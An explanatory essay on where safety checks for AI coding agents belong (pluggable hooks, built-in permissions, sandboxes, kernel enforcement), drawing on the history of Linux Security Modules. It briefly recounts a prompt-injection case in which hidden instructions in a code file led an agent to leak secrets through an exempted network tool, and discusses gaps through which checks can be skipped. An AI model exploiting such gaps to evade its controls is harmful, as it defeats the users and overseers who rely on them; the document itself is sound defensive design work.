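# Safety enforcement for AI agents: pluggable hooks or the core runtime, judged by the history of Linux Security Modules

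## The question and the basic concepts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command line (a shell), a file editor or a web service. Because an agent can change files, send messages and run programs, something has to decide which of those actions may go ahead. Developers can put that decision in hooks, which are points where the agent software calls code from a customer or a security vendor. They can also build it into the agent software itself or leave it to the operating system. The developers of Linux faced a similar choice in 2001 for the kernel, the core of the operating system. They created Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that keeps the checkpoints in the kernel and leaves the rules to separate modules. The history of LSM can help agent developers, who are still working out whether safety checks should be something customers plug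 in or a part of the core that everybody gets.

### From a request to an effect

To delete a file, a language model must emit a structured request for other software to carry out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The request is called a tool call and consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls is the runtime, which many sources call the harness. Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

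*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a tool call. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The runtime sends the model this request and a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a call to the shell tool that specifies a folder and a command to run there, which prints the README file. The runtime runs the command, tags the output with the call's identifier and sends the enlarged conversation back to the model, which may reply with another call. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead, possibly after hundreds of calls. The natural time for a check is just before execution, when the runtime has a full description of the action but has not yet carried it out.

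Tools run in different places, so a check on one may not cover another. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's application normally sees only the result. Other tools come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Codex confines its own shell tool in a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on files, network and processes. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own guardrails. The tool list in the Codex example includes one such tool, a weather service.

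### Hooks and built-in controls

A hook is a fixed point where a program calls code that someone else supplies, and that code may observe, change or refuse the operation. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example of a refusal. The model generates a tool call to run a shell command that would delete a build folder. Before running the command, Claude Code fires an event. It checks the tool's name against a pattern in the customer's configuration, then checks the command against a narrower condition. If both match, it runs the customer's script and passes it the details of the call. The script detects the destructive deletion and returns "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then cancels the call and passes the reason to the model.

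If the script had returned nothing, the call would have gone on to Claude Code's ordinary permission procedure, because returning nothing does not count as approval. That procedure is a built-in control, a check that ships inside the runtime and works without any added hook. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* product page, the agent "requires explicit permission before modifying files or running commands". The Codex sandbox is another built-in control. A single tool call can therefore be checked by a hook and a built-in control, one after the other, and much of the practical dispute is about which rules belong in which.

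### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging such checks dates from 1972, when a panel studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to defeat the system from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

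Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism and gave a reason for each:

- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its answers are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the same standard as the monitor.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

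Anderson then checked a commercial operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended the confinement while it worked on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was much too large to verify. The same two objections can apply to an agent runtime. A runtime that checks shell commands but not other tools does not always invoke the check, and developers who treat the whole runtime as the monitor must verify all of it.

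Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for constant invocation, meaning that every path to a protected operation goes through the check. Taken strictly, the principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires a reliable way to identify who is behind each request, and reusing an earlier decision is suspect because the permission may have changed since. A specification cannot guarantee all this by itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for how systems should release high-risk AI actions, lists complete mediation and the absence of alternative paths among its deployment assumptions, so whoever installs the system must make them true.

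*Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents a gate for agent frameworks, describes weaker and stronger ways to ensure that every tool call passes through the gate. The weakest relies on programmers to route every call through the one point where the framework invokes tools. A scanner can then search the code for direct calls that skip the gate. It catches accidental bypasses but misses calls whose target is chosen while the program runs, as well as calls inside third-party code. The strongest method doesn't depend on programmers' discipline. The operating system intercepts the tools' actions, or network rules allow tool processes to reach only the gate. This method takes more work to integrate, and its guarantee still extends only to the channels that the interception covers.

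### Where the check sits and who writes the rules

Arguments about agent safety often merge two questions. One is where to put the checkpoint, the place where the program stops for a permission check. The other is who writes the policy, the rules that determine what is allowed. Anderson already separated the two, with the mechanism enforcing the policy and an authority outside the program deciding what is in it.

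*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, analyses eleven attacks on agent products. In one, Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but its list of exceptions included a network utility that could also send data out. Hidden instructions in a code file could therefore make the agent leak secrets. The fault was in the policy, so enforcing the same list from inside the kernel would have let the same data through. The paper's summary links three of the eleven attacks to a failure of complete mediation and six to excessive privilege. The researchers chose the cases, so the counts don't show how common each failure is, but they suggest that moving the checkpoint would fix only some of the problems.

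The best figures on policy authorship come from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,116 statements from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and classed 1,361 as policies. Of these, 1,127 concerned something a computer could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. Only 26.4% of the observable policies spelled out everything a machine would need to apply them. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs its tests, and the remaining 9.4% depended on the task. No runtime vendor could write most of these rules in advance. Many of them concern workflow, however, and the proportions might well be different for safety rules alone.

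Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent, which has read the project, should write the concrete rule, and that the operating system kernel should enforce it. Rules from a higher authority load before the agent starts, and the agent cannot weaken them. This design enforces rules at a lower level than most products do but moves the writing of rules closer to the task, so where rules are enforced is a separate question from who writes them.

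### Four arrangements

Combining the answers gives four main designs.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the checkpoint | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pluggable checkpoint, pluggable policy | A customer or vendor, for example by wrapping each tool | The same customer or vendor |
| Core checkpoint, pluggable policy | The runtime's developers | Customers, administrators or vendors |
| Both in the core | The runtime's developers | The runtime's developers |
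| Enforcement beneath the runtime | The operating system or a monitor on the host machine | An administrator, a platform operator or even the agent |

Some products do not fit a single row. Claude Code fires its pre-execution event on every tool call with one exception, so the checkpoint is part of the core, but no customer rule applies there until someone installs a hook. The system in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) is a purer case of the core checkpoint with pluggable policy. Its core interface fixes where monitors connect, and separately registered code defines each monitor's input, stored state and logic.

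The case for hooks is mostly about policy. A bank and a game studio want different rules, each knows its own requirements better than the runtime's vendor does, and either can change a script without waiting for a new release. The case for built-in controls is that they ship with the runtime and so reach even people who never install anything. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for personal agents. They want authorisation checkpoints to be "first-class control primitives" of the runtime, whereas existing open-source systems commonly treat permissions as application settings or wrappers around tools. Managed settings, which let an administrator impose hooks that users cannot switch off, narrow the gap inside an organisation but do not help somebody working alone.

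Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, saw "little chance" of securing a system by retrofit if its designers had not planned for security from the start. Anderson pointed to successful penetrations of systems whose security was added later or relied on fixing all known bugs. This is good evidence for building in the checkpoint, but much weaker evidence for building in the policy, which Anderson's own design took from outside. The strongest arguments on the two sides therefore answer different questions, and a core checkpoint with pluggable policy can satisfy a good part of both. This design is weak when the user has loaded no policy.

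### Why Linux, and where the comparison misleads

Linux chose that arrangement under pressure similar to what agent developers now face from customers and vendors with their own rules. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, recounts that the US National Security Agency presented its own access controls for Linux in March 2001, while several other projects each maintained a separate kernel patch. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, replied by describing a general framework that could support any of their security models. The framework's weakness is that it adds no security by itself.

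But an operating system, unlike a runtime, occupies the lowest layer of the software. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), this position naturally meets the requirement that programs cannot bypass the monitor. The processor also keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory. A runtime is often an ordinary process with the user's rights, and the commands it starts for the agent may have the same rights unless a sandbox removes some. Anthropic warns that command hooks also run with the user's full permissions. The kernel gets much of its tamper resistance from hardware, but a runtime has to get it another way. To protect their enforcement engine, Zheng and colleagues have a privileged process load it into the kernel before the agent starts.

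The two also see different things. Monitors at the tool layer, as *Kairos* (2026) puts it, "see only the actions an agent declares", whereas a monitor on the host observes every event that crosses its boundary. But the tool layer offers context that a kernel lacks when it sees a file being opened. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places its monitor at the tool call so that a rule can refer to which model call produced a message, or which approvals lie behind an action.

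Traditional permissions suit programs with a settled purpose. On Android, an app's developer selects permissions for a fixed set of functions, and the user reviews them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no such developer, that the user states the task in ordinary language, and that the task can change along the way. Experience with Linux policies for stable programs may therefore make agent policies look easier to write than they are.

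Kernel checks are also deterministic. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that agent systems rely on language models for security, and that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which a 99% reliable monitor errs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* avoids part of this difficulty by treating the model as untrusted and keeping enforcement outside it. That works if the hook is a script that compares a command with a list, but not if it calls another language model for a verdict, which Claude Code also permits. The history of Linux Security Modules offers little guidance on hooks of that second kind.

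## How Linux Security Modules divide the kernel from the policy

### The 2001 summit

Peter Loscocco of the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a large kernel patch that adds mandatory access control, at a meeting of 65 kernel developers in San Jose, California. On an ordinary Linux system, access is discretionary, meaning that a file's owner decides who else may read or change it. Under mandatory access control, only a security administrator can set the rules. SELinux rules can also depend on which program is running. For example, a user may write to the system's password file, but only through the program for changing passwords (Farrow, 2001, *Linux 2.5 Kernel Developers Summit*).

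SELinux already separated its checks from its policy. *The Linux 2.5 kernel summit* (Corbet, 2001) describes many checkpoints in the kernel and a separate security manager that held the rules, so different sites could enforce different policies on the same system. According to Farrow, Torvalds liked the code but did not want to choose between the competing projects. The NSA's work might be acceptable if a function call could replace each section of code it had added, so that anyone who didn't want the extra security could supply a function that simply returned.

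Torvalds explained the idea the following week in emails that Walsh reposted in *RE: LSM changes for 2.5.59* (2003). Security specialists could not agree on the right model, and makers of small embedded devices were happy with the traditional rule that the superuser, called root, may do anything. Torvalds would therefore accept either something as simple as that rule or something "truly generic", in which SELinux was one module that people could load. The kernel would hold a table of pointers to functions, and the module would supply the functions. He wanted this partly for engineering reasons and partly to avoid choosing between the models himself. "I want the indirection that gets _me_ out of that picture," he wrote. The market could then decide which policies people used.

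Crispin Cowan of WireX, a Linux security company, started a project to build the framework, and its mailing list drew 202 subscribers in about a day. In August 2002 five of the developers, Smalley and colleagues, presented the design at a security conference. They listed three requirements from Torvalds:

- The framework must be truly generic, so that changing the security model only means loading a different module.
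- It must be conceptually simple and efficient, and disturb the kernel as little as possible.
- It must support the kernel's existing capabilities logic as an optional module. Capabilities divide root's power into separate privileges, which the kernel can assign to individual processes.

Each security project wanted to rebuild its existing system as a module without losing much protection or speed. Most only wanted to refuse things that Linux would otherwise allow. A few also wanted to allow things that Linux would refuse, and some wanted to move the ordinary permission checks into a module so that they could replace them. A framework with all of these features would have been too invasive for the kernel developers, so the LSM team limited it to access control and did not aim to support security auditing. Walsh reposted the emails to protest this decision, arguing that the result was neither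 simple nor generic. His complaint that it was not generic has some basis, because the framework was designed only for access control.

### One hook, step by step

Smalley and colleagues illustrate the design with the kernel function that creates a directory. A program asks for a new directory at a certain path, and the kernel proceeds as follows:

1. The kernel looks up the path and finds its own internal record of the parent directory.
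2. It locks the parent and runs the ordinary checks, including whether this user may create anything there. If a check fails, the program gets an error and the module never sees the request.
3. It confirms that the filesystem can create directories at all.
4. It calls the hook, passing along the parent directory, the new entry and the permissions that the new directory would have.
5. The module applies its policy and returns either zero, which lets the operation continue, or an error code.
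6. On an error, the kernel abandons the operation and passes the code back to the program. Otherwise, the filesystem creates the directory.
7. After a success, the kernel calls a second hook so that the module can label the new directory. This hook cannot change the outcome.

Every access hook calls the module to decide whether a subject S may perform an operation OP on an internal kernel object OBJ. In this example, S is the process that made the request, OP is the creation of a directory and OBJ is the parent directory. The kernel provides all three and acts on the decision, which the module alone makes.

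The position of the hook matters because the kernel has different information at different stages of a request. *Linux Security Module Framework*, a companion paper by the same five developers, including Wright and Cowan, explains why they did not check requests at the system call, where a program enters the kernel. At that stage the path is still text, and the object it refers to may change before the kernel acts on the request. By the time the request reaches the disk, the kernel has discarded the path. The full context is available to a module only between these two points.

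Torvalds had other reasons for not putting security checks at system calls. System calls have to be fast, and a check on each one would slow down every program. It is also hard to tell from the call alone whether an operation is sensitive, because a program uses the same call to write to the password file as to write to the null device, which discards data.

A single hook in the kernel's general permission function would have been simpler, but that function does not know the type of operation, or the name and permissions of a file being created. The developers therefore placed separate hooks in each operation, and the number of hooks grew. Kroah-Hartman, in *Using the Kernel Security Module Interface*, counted 88 functions that a module had to supply for kernel 2.5.31, although most security models needed only a minority of them. Torvalds had expected at most about 200 places to intercept.

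Kroah-Hartman also wrote a small module that shows that a policy can be very different from anything the kernel's developers would have planned. It stops any program from starting with root's group identity unless a particular USB device is plugged in. The module needs only one hook, which the kernel calls just before it starts a new program. Its other 87 functions return a value that lets the kernel continue. Kroah-Hartman warned readers not to rely on the module, because it doesn't stop a process already running as root from copying itself. Hooks exist for that case, but the module's author has to use them.

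### Labels that the kernel stores but does not read

Many policies depend on data stored for each object. SELinux, for example, gives every process and file a type and makes decisions by comparing types. Kernel developers cannot know in advance what data a module will store, so LSM adds a security field to the kernel's internal records. The field points to data that only the module interprets. Smalley and colleagues list nine kinds of record with this field, including processes, files, open files, filesystems, network packets and individual messages between processes. Torvalds had guessed that there would be five to ten kinds.

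The developers attached the label to the file itself rather than to its name, since one file can have several names and a label on one of them would not cover the others. This also let them label pipes and network sockets, which aren't files on a disk but use the same kind of record as files do.

The module has to manage these fields almost entirely by itself, including allocating and freeing memory for the label and preventing two processors from changing it at once. It also has to deal with objects that existed before it started. It can leave them to the ordinary Linux checks, search the kernel's records and label them all at the start, or label each one when a program next uses it. The first option is the easiest, but then the module's policy does not apply to those objects.

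Torvalds had suggested that each process could have its own pointer to a policy. An administrator at the physical console could then work entirely outside the security model, while network services ran inside one they could not leave. The LSM developers instead used one table of functions for the whole system. This gave up a convenient way to separate administration from other work, but it meant that the same hooks applied to every process.

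An LSM module has full access to the kernel's memory, and the kernel does not protect itself from the module. Some research systems of the time did restrict code added to a kernel. SPIN, for instance, required extensions to be written in a language that confined them to their own data, and it limited their processor time. Smalley and colleagues argue that further safety checks on LSM modules would be superfluous, because a system's security already depends on whoever writes its policy. They relied on root to approve a module before it could load, and recommended that third parties review its source code. By Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, the module is therefore part of what someone has to verify, and a small framework does not make a large module easier to check.

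### Why most hooks can only refuse

A restrictive hook can refuse what the core would allow, but it cannot allow what the core refuses. An authoritative hook can override the core in either direction. The hook in the directory example is restrictive, because a request that fails the ordinary checks never reaches it.

Most LSM hooks are restrictive, largely because of how the kernel's code was written before LSM existed. The kernel abandons a request as soon as it finds an error, which can happen at many points. With authoritative hooks, the developers would have had to call the module at each of those points. Restrictive hooks need only one call, after the other checks have passed. They also make it harder for a faulty module to grant access by mistake.

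The capabilities logic needed an exception because it exists to allow operations that the ordinary checks refuse. For example, a process that does not own a file may still open it if it holds the privilege to override file permissions. Kernel code already called a function named "capable" in more than 500 places to check for such privileges. The LSM developers turned this function into a wrapper around a hook, so a module can overrule a refusal only where the kernel already allowed exceptions for privileged processes.

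Smalley and colleagues considered a more radical design that would have moved all access control out of the kernel and into a default module, making authoritative hooks much easier to provide. They decided against it because the existing checks were mixed up with error handling and other code throughout the kernel. Removing them would have required a very large patch and almost certainly introduced new security bugs. They left open the possibility of trying again once LSM was established.

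Silicon Graphics (SGI), a computer maker that took part in the project, had already written a patch for authoritative hooks. In *Authoritative Hooks*, Cowan (2001) announced on 5 November that the project would not accept the patch before submitting LSM to the kernel developers. The patch was more invasive, made it easier for a module to undermine the kernel's own checks by accident, and was more likely to introduce an error into the kernel. Cowan presented the decision as a matter of timing: "We must walk before we can run."

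Casey Schaufler, who managed SGI's work on trusted systems, answered within half an hour. In *Re: Authoritative Hooks*, Schaufler (2001) accused the group of deciding "to compromise the product in order to make the sale". SGI had a dozen years of experience with similar work and considered Cowan's concerns insignificant compared with the limits of restrictive hooks. Schaufler also predicted that backward compatibility would prevent a later change. That prediction has held up well, although he eventually defended the rule.

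### The argument returns in 2023

A proposal for BPF challenged the rule again. BPF is a system for loading small programs into the running kernel, often to monitor it or handle network traffic. Creating BPF objects can require broad privileges that also permit many unrelated things. *New BPF map and BTF security LSM hooks* (Nakryiko, 2023) proposed hooks that could return three kinds of value. A negative number would refuse the operation, zero would leave the decision to the kernel's usual checks, and a positive number would let the operation skip the privilege check.

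Nakryiko argued that this would make systems safer, because programs could run with no special privileges and a module would make exceptions for the few that an organisation had examined and trusted. Under the restrictive rule, the administrator must give a program broad privileges and rely on a module to narrow them. If the module's policy fails to load, the program keeps all of those privileges, possibly for a long time before anyone notices. Programs lose access when a policy that only grants exceptions fails to load, so somebody is likely to complain. The restrictive rule also didn't help programs in containers that use separate user namespaces, because the kernel did not accept privileges from inside such a namespace for these BPF operations.

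Paul Moore, who maintains LSM, rejected the proposal. Moore replied that an operation that needs a certain privilege on one Linux system should need it on every other, and that administrators should know that enabling a security module will never weaken the existing controls. Moore recalled an early SELinux machine whose owner put it on a public network, published the root password and invited people to try to use root's powers. The system held up quite well after some revisions to the policy. Moore also mentioned organisations that use restrictive modules to divide root's powers between separate roles, as they must for legal or contractual reasons.

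Kees Cook, another kernel developer, was more sympathetic. Kernel code often allows an operation if either some other check or a privilege check succeeds, and Cook thought Nakryiko could rewrite the proposal in that form. But Cook agreed that the version under discussion looked too much like a bypass. Schaufler now argued for the restrictive side. He said the BPF developers could refine the BPF privilege themselves, since they controlled what it covered, and that the debate over authoritative hooks "was closed long ago".

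Cowan's arguments in 2001 were mostly about getting a patch accepted, and would have lost their force once it was. Moore's arguments in 2023 were about a guarantee that administrators had come to depend on, so the rule became harder to change as more people used the framework. Nakryiko's point about failed policies is still a good one. Neither Moore nor Schaufler really answered it, and Schaufler replied only that they could not solve the problem of badly configured systems.

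The BPF developers then put the exception in BPF itself. A later design, called BPF token, lets an administrator delegate selected BPF functions to a container. The core kernel grants this narrower permission, and security modules can only restrict it further. Agent runtimes with hooks that can only restrict access also need fine-grained permissions in the core. If the core offers only full shell access or none, a customer whose agent needs some shell access has to grant full access and trust a hook to reduce it.

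### What the hooks cost

Torvalds had said that the overhead of calling a function through a pointer was acceptable. Smalley and colleagues measured it in 2002 by comparing standard kernels with kernels that included LSM.

| Test | Addition to the standard kernel | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | LSM with the capabilities module | 0% on four processors, 0.3% on one |
| Web server | LSM, including hooks in the packet filter | About 5% on one processor, 7% on two |
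| Web server | LSM without the packet-filter hooks | 1 to 2% |
| Web server | LSM with SELinux | About 16% on one processor, 21% on two |

Compiling is mostly computation, so few of its operations reach a hook. A busy web server calls the network hooks for every packet it handles. The paper describes the 5 to 7% overhead as too high and identifies the packet-filter hooks as the part to optimise. It says the higher SELinux figure on two processors was probably due to locking, which keeps processors from changing the same data at once.

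All of these figures are relative to a kernel without LSM, so the SELinux results include the framework's overhead. Subtracting that overhead leaves roughly two-thirds of the slowdown, which came from SELinux making policy decisions rather than from the kernel calling the hooks. Other modules would have given different results.

The team also timed individual kernel operations. Opening and closing a file took 2.7% longer and deleting an empty one took 3.1% longer, because the kernel checks permission for every directory along a path. They gave 5.1% as the worst case, for a call that waits for activity on network connections. But their results also include larger differences, such as 8% for deleting a ten-kilobyte file, and an 18% gain in one communication test that they could not explain. Differences of a few per cent in these tests may therefore be noise, so the compilation and web-server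 tests are a better guide.

These measurements also predate a 2024 change, in which the kernel developers replaced the calls through pointers with static calls, which the kernel converts into direct calls when it starts. The change makes each hook faster to call but does not speed up a module's own decision.

### Objections from outside and inside the kernel

Two established security projects refused to use LSM. One was Rule Set Based Access Control (RSBAC), whose developer, Amon Ott, tried the framework before rejecting it. A trial version for the new 2.6 kernel used LSM hooks where they were available and RSBAC's own hooks elsewhere. After weeks of thought and discussion with other developers, Ott announced on the RSBAC website that the project would drop LSM and return to its original hooks. He thought LSM offered too few hooks and exposed too much of the kernel's internals.

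Ott (2007), in *Against LSM*, explained the second objection to a user who had asked about rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside a system. A module that registers with LSM receives pointers to many critical kernel structures and an overview of most accesses. Hostile code could register and receive the same information. Ott conceded that such attacks were possible without LSM, but considered them more likely with it.

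The developers of grsecurity, a patch that hardens the Linux kernel, made a similar objection. They expected every Linux distribution to enable LSM, so even people who never loaded a security module would face the added risk. They also doubted that a framework would persuade more people to use strong access control, and complained that LSM did not let several modules run together.

The LSM developers partly agreed that the framework had too few hooks. Wright (2003), in *Re: grsecurity in 2.5?*, accepted that some parts of grsecurity could not work as a module because LSM had no hooks in the relevant code. This left little reason to convert only the parts that would fit. Hernández García-Hierro (2005), in *Thoughts on the "No Linux Security Modules framework" old claims*, answered the RSBAC objections point by point, saying that the framework had developed considerably since Ott first called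 it incomplete. Ott still rejected the argument that LSM had no overhead. In a follow-up the same month, Hernández García-Hierro agreed with Ott that the way modules combined needed better documentation.

The objection about rootkits is harder to assess, since none of these critics measured how much easier an attack became. It was strongest when a running kernel could accept new security modules, which later versions don't allow. It also applies only to an attacker who can already load code into the kernel, and, as Ott acknowledged, such an attacker has other options.

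Some kernel developers worried instead that there were too many hooks. In September 2002 Christoph Hellwig complained that adding more without enough thought would make the kernel unmaintainable. Smalley (2002), in *Re: LSM changes for 2.5.38*, replied that the hooks were primarily restrictive, so they supplemented the existing Linux checks rather than replacing them. This explains why the kernel had two checks in the same place, but developers still had to maintain both.

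Another complaint was that people had added hooks because their own module needed them, not because the hooks were generally useful. *Re: What went wrong with LSM* (2003), a developer's defence of the project, answers that SELinux was a suitable model for the hooks because it was itself a general framework that already supported several kinds of access control and covered more of the kernel than most other projects. The message also says the team was surprised when Torvalds applied its first patch without any discussion on the kernel mailing list. Choosing SELinux may well have been reasonable, but the hooks followed the needs of one system and had less public review than the team had expected.

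SELinux's success eventually endangered the framework. Some developers thought SELinux could express any policy and saw no need to keep hooks for other modules, so in 2006 they proposed removing LSM. They had a reasonable case, because an interface with only one user adds code without giving anyone a choice. But projects such as RSBAC showed that people still wanted other approaches, although RSBAC itself had stayed outside the framework.

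The dispute resumed when the kernel developers discussed whether to include Smack, another access-control module. According to Linux Magazine's *Security Models for the Kernel*, James Morris did not object to Smack but criticised LSM, because only SELinux used it. Torvalds replied that LSM was staying, and that its whole purpose was to get away from security developers who each insisted that only their own version was correct. He was ready to accept both Smack and another module, AppArmor, to end the quarrel. Smalley objected that Torvalds opposed making the scheduler, which shares out processor time, pluggable, and asked why security should be different. One answer is that the security developers had never agreed on a policy, so removing the hooks would have forced Torvalds to choose one.

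## How agent products divide work between hooks and built-in controls

Most of the main coding agents ship with both hooks and built-in controls. The hooks work in much the same way across products, while the built-in controls vary more. Users who have configured nothing are protected only by the built-in controls.

### The hook protocol

Claude Code, Codex and Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, can all run a customer's code just before a tool call. Mistral's *Hooks* lists typical uses, such as blocking a dangerous call, rewriting a call's arguments or making the model retry an answer. File formats and option names differ between products, but a hook is generally set up with an event and a matcher, receives a record of the call and returns a response.

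Claude Code and Codex both fire an event called PreToolUse after the model writes the arguments of a tool call and before the runtime acts on them. They also fire events at other times, such as when a session starts or a tool finishes. Customers use many of these for chores such as formatting code or keeping logs. A hook that runs after a tool has finished cannot undo what the tool did.

The matcher is a pattern that the runtime compares with the tool's name. "Bash" selects shell commands, and a longer pattern can select every tool from one MCP server. In Claude Code, a second filter can check the tool's arguments, so a hook can run only for edits to files of a certain type.

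If the pattern matches, the hook receives a record of the call in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex sends the tool's name and arguments, an identifier for the call, the working folder, the model's name and the current permission mode. It usually adds the location of the conversation transcript, so a hook can look up what the user asked for, although OpenAI warns that the transcript's format may change. Before sending the record, Claude Code converts file paths to their full form, which Anthropic says prevents anyone from getting past a path check by writing the same path differently. For an MCP tool, Claude Code also reports where the server's definition came from, and Anthropic advises customers to base trust on that origin rather than the server's name.

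An LSM hook receives the kernel's record of a file or process, but an agent hook mostly receives text. A developer writing a hook for shell commands therefore has to work out from the text what a command will do.

The hook then returns its answer. Claude Code accepts four decisions:

- "Deny" cancels the call and gives the model the reason.
- "Ask" shows the user a permission prompt, with a label that identifies where the hook came from.
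- "Allow" normally lets the call go ahead without a prompt.
- "Defer" pauses the agent at the call so that another program can collect an answer and resume the session later. It works only when a program, not a person at a terminal, is running Claude Code.

A hook can also replace the arguments that the model wrote. Codex accepts refusals and rewritten arguments at this event, but it does not yet support "ask". Codex currently runs only commands as hooks, while Claude Code can also call a web service or an MCP tool, put a single question to a Claude model, or start a second agent that reads files before it decides.

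### How much a hook can grant

Both products also have a PermissionRequest event, which fires when the runtime is about to ask the user for permission. A hook can approve or refuse the request for the user, and if it does neither, the user sees the prompt as usual. In Codex, these requests include shell commands that need to run outside the sandbox. A carelessly written hook can therefore give the agent access that the user would have refused.

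Agent hooks are partly restrictive and partly authoritative, in the terms of the LSM debate. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook can block a call even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, but it cannot approve a call that the settings forbid. Its approval can replace a permission prompt, except for MCP tools whose server marks them as requiring a person's involvement.

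In Claude Code, a hook can let an action skip the permission prompt, but it can't override a rule that forbids the action. Companies can therefore use hooks to reduce prompts, but the limit contains the damage from a faulty script only if someone has written those rules. Linux made a similar compromise with its "capable" hook.

### A refused command, step by step

Anthropic gives the full configuration for the hook that stops Claude from deleting a build folder. The customer saves a short script in the project's folder and adds a settings entry that names the event (PreToolUse), the matcher ("Bash"), a condition and the script's location. The condition selects shell commands that use "rm", the standard command for deleting files. Claude then tries to run "rm -rf /tmp/build", which would delete a temporary build folder and its contents without asking for confirmation.

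1. Claude Code fires the PreToolUse event, with a record that contains the tool's name and the full command.
2. It compares the tool's name with the matcher. They agree, so it goes on to the condition.
3. It compares the command with the condition, which also matches. If the model had asked to run the project's tests instead, Claude Code would have stopped here and never started the script.
4. The script reads the record, extracts the command and searches it for "rm -rf". It finds this text, so it prints a JSON answer with the decision "deny" and a reason.
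5. Claude Code reads the answer, cancels the call and shows Claude the reason.

A command to delete one named file would also have started the script, but the search would have found nothing, so the normal permission check would have decided whether to allow it.

The script is easy to write and gives the same result every time, but it recognises only the wording its author thought of. The filter that determines when the hook runs also has limits. When Claude Code cannot determine which commands a piece of shell code will run, it starts the hook regardless of the filter's condition. Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and tells customers to put hard allow or deny rules in the built-in permission system instead.

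### Claude Code's permission rules and modes

A permission rule names a tool and a pattern for its arguments, much like the condition in the example. For instance, a customer can forbid Claude Code to read certain paths. The runtime applies the rule itself, so the customer doesn't have to write or maintain a script.

The permission mode determines what happens to calls that the rules leave open. The default is to ask the user. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, so the user sees fewer prompts. A hook can still return "ask" in this mode, which normally sends the call to the user rather than to the classifier.

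Some calls, such as writes to protected paths and requests to run commands outside the sandbox, also trigger Claude Code's own checks. The classifier can refuse these calls before the user sees a prompt. If it approves one, the user normally still sees the prompt that the hook requested. A hook can therefore add a human decision to the built-in procedure but cannot use one to override a built-in refusal.

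### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of built-in controls in Codex. The sandbox mode limits what commands can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default on a user's own computer, commands can write only in the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders) and have no network access. Codex can read and edit files and run commands there without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to run a command that uses the network.

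OpenAI recommends these settings for folders under version control, where a developer can inspect and reverse changes, and a read-only mode for other folders. Codex's web search tool has a separate setting and by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to malicious instructions on websites, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

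The sandbox keeps some folders inside the workspace read-only, including ".git", which holds the project's version history, and ".codex", where a project can keep its hook configuration. The agent's commands therefore cannot rewrite hook settings stored there. This meets part of Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be tamper-proof, and a hook would struggle to protect itself this way.

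A user can change the sandbox and the approval prompts separately. Turning off the prompts leaves the sandbox in place, so Codex does what it can within the sandbox's limits. Under a stricter policy, Codex automatically runs only known-safe read commands and asks about the rest. Another setting removes both the sandbox and the prompts, but OpenAI does not recommend it.

Codex's sandbox does not cover apps and MCP tools, so Codex relies on approvals for them. It always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled as destructive. This protection depends on the tool's developer labelling it correctly.

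Codex's cloud version handles secrets, such as passwords and access keys, differently. It first prepares a container with network access to install the software the project needs. Before the agent starts, it removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network. Because those secrets are gone, Codex does not need a later check on whether the agent may use them.

OpenAI is also testing finer controls. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes beta profiles that set read, write or no access for particular paths and list the internet domains that commands may contact. For example, a profile can make a project writable but keep commands from opening the files that typically hold its passwords. More specific rules override broader ones, and if two rules cover the same path, the one that denies access takes precedence. Such a profile lets a customer grant limited shell access directly, instead of granting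 broad access and relying on a hook to narrow it, the arrangement Nakryiko criticised in Linux.

### A model that reviews requests

Approval prompts interrupt people, so OpenAI offers Auto-review, which sends eligible requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI describes the reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives a compact transcript and the exact proposed action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does.

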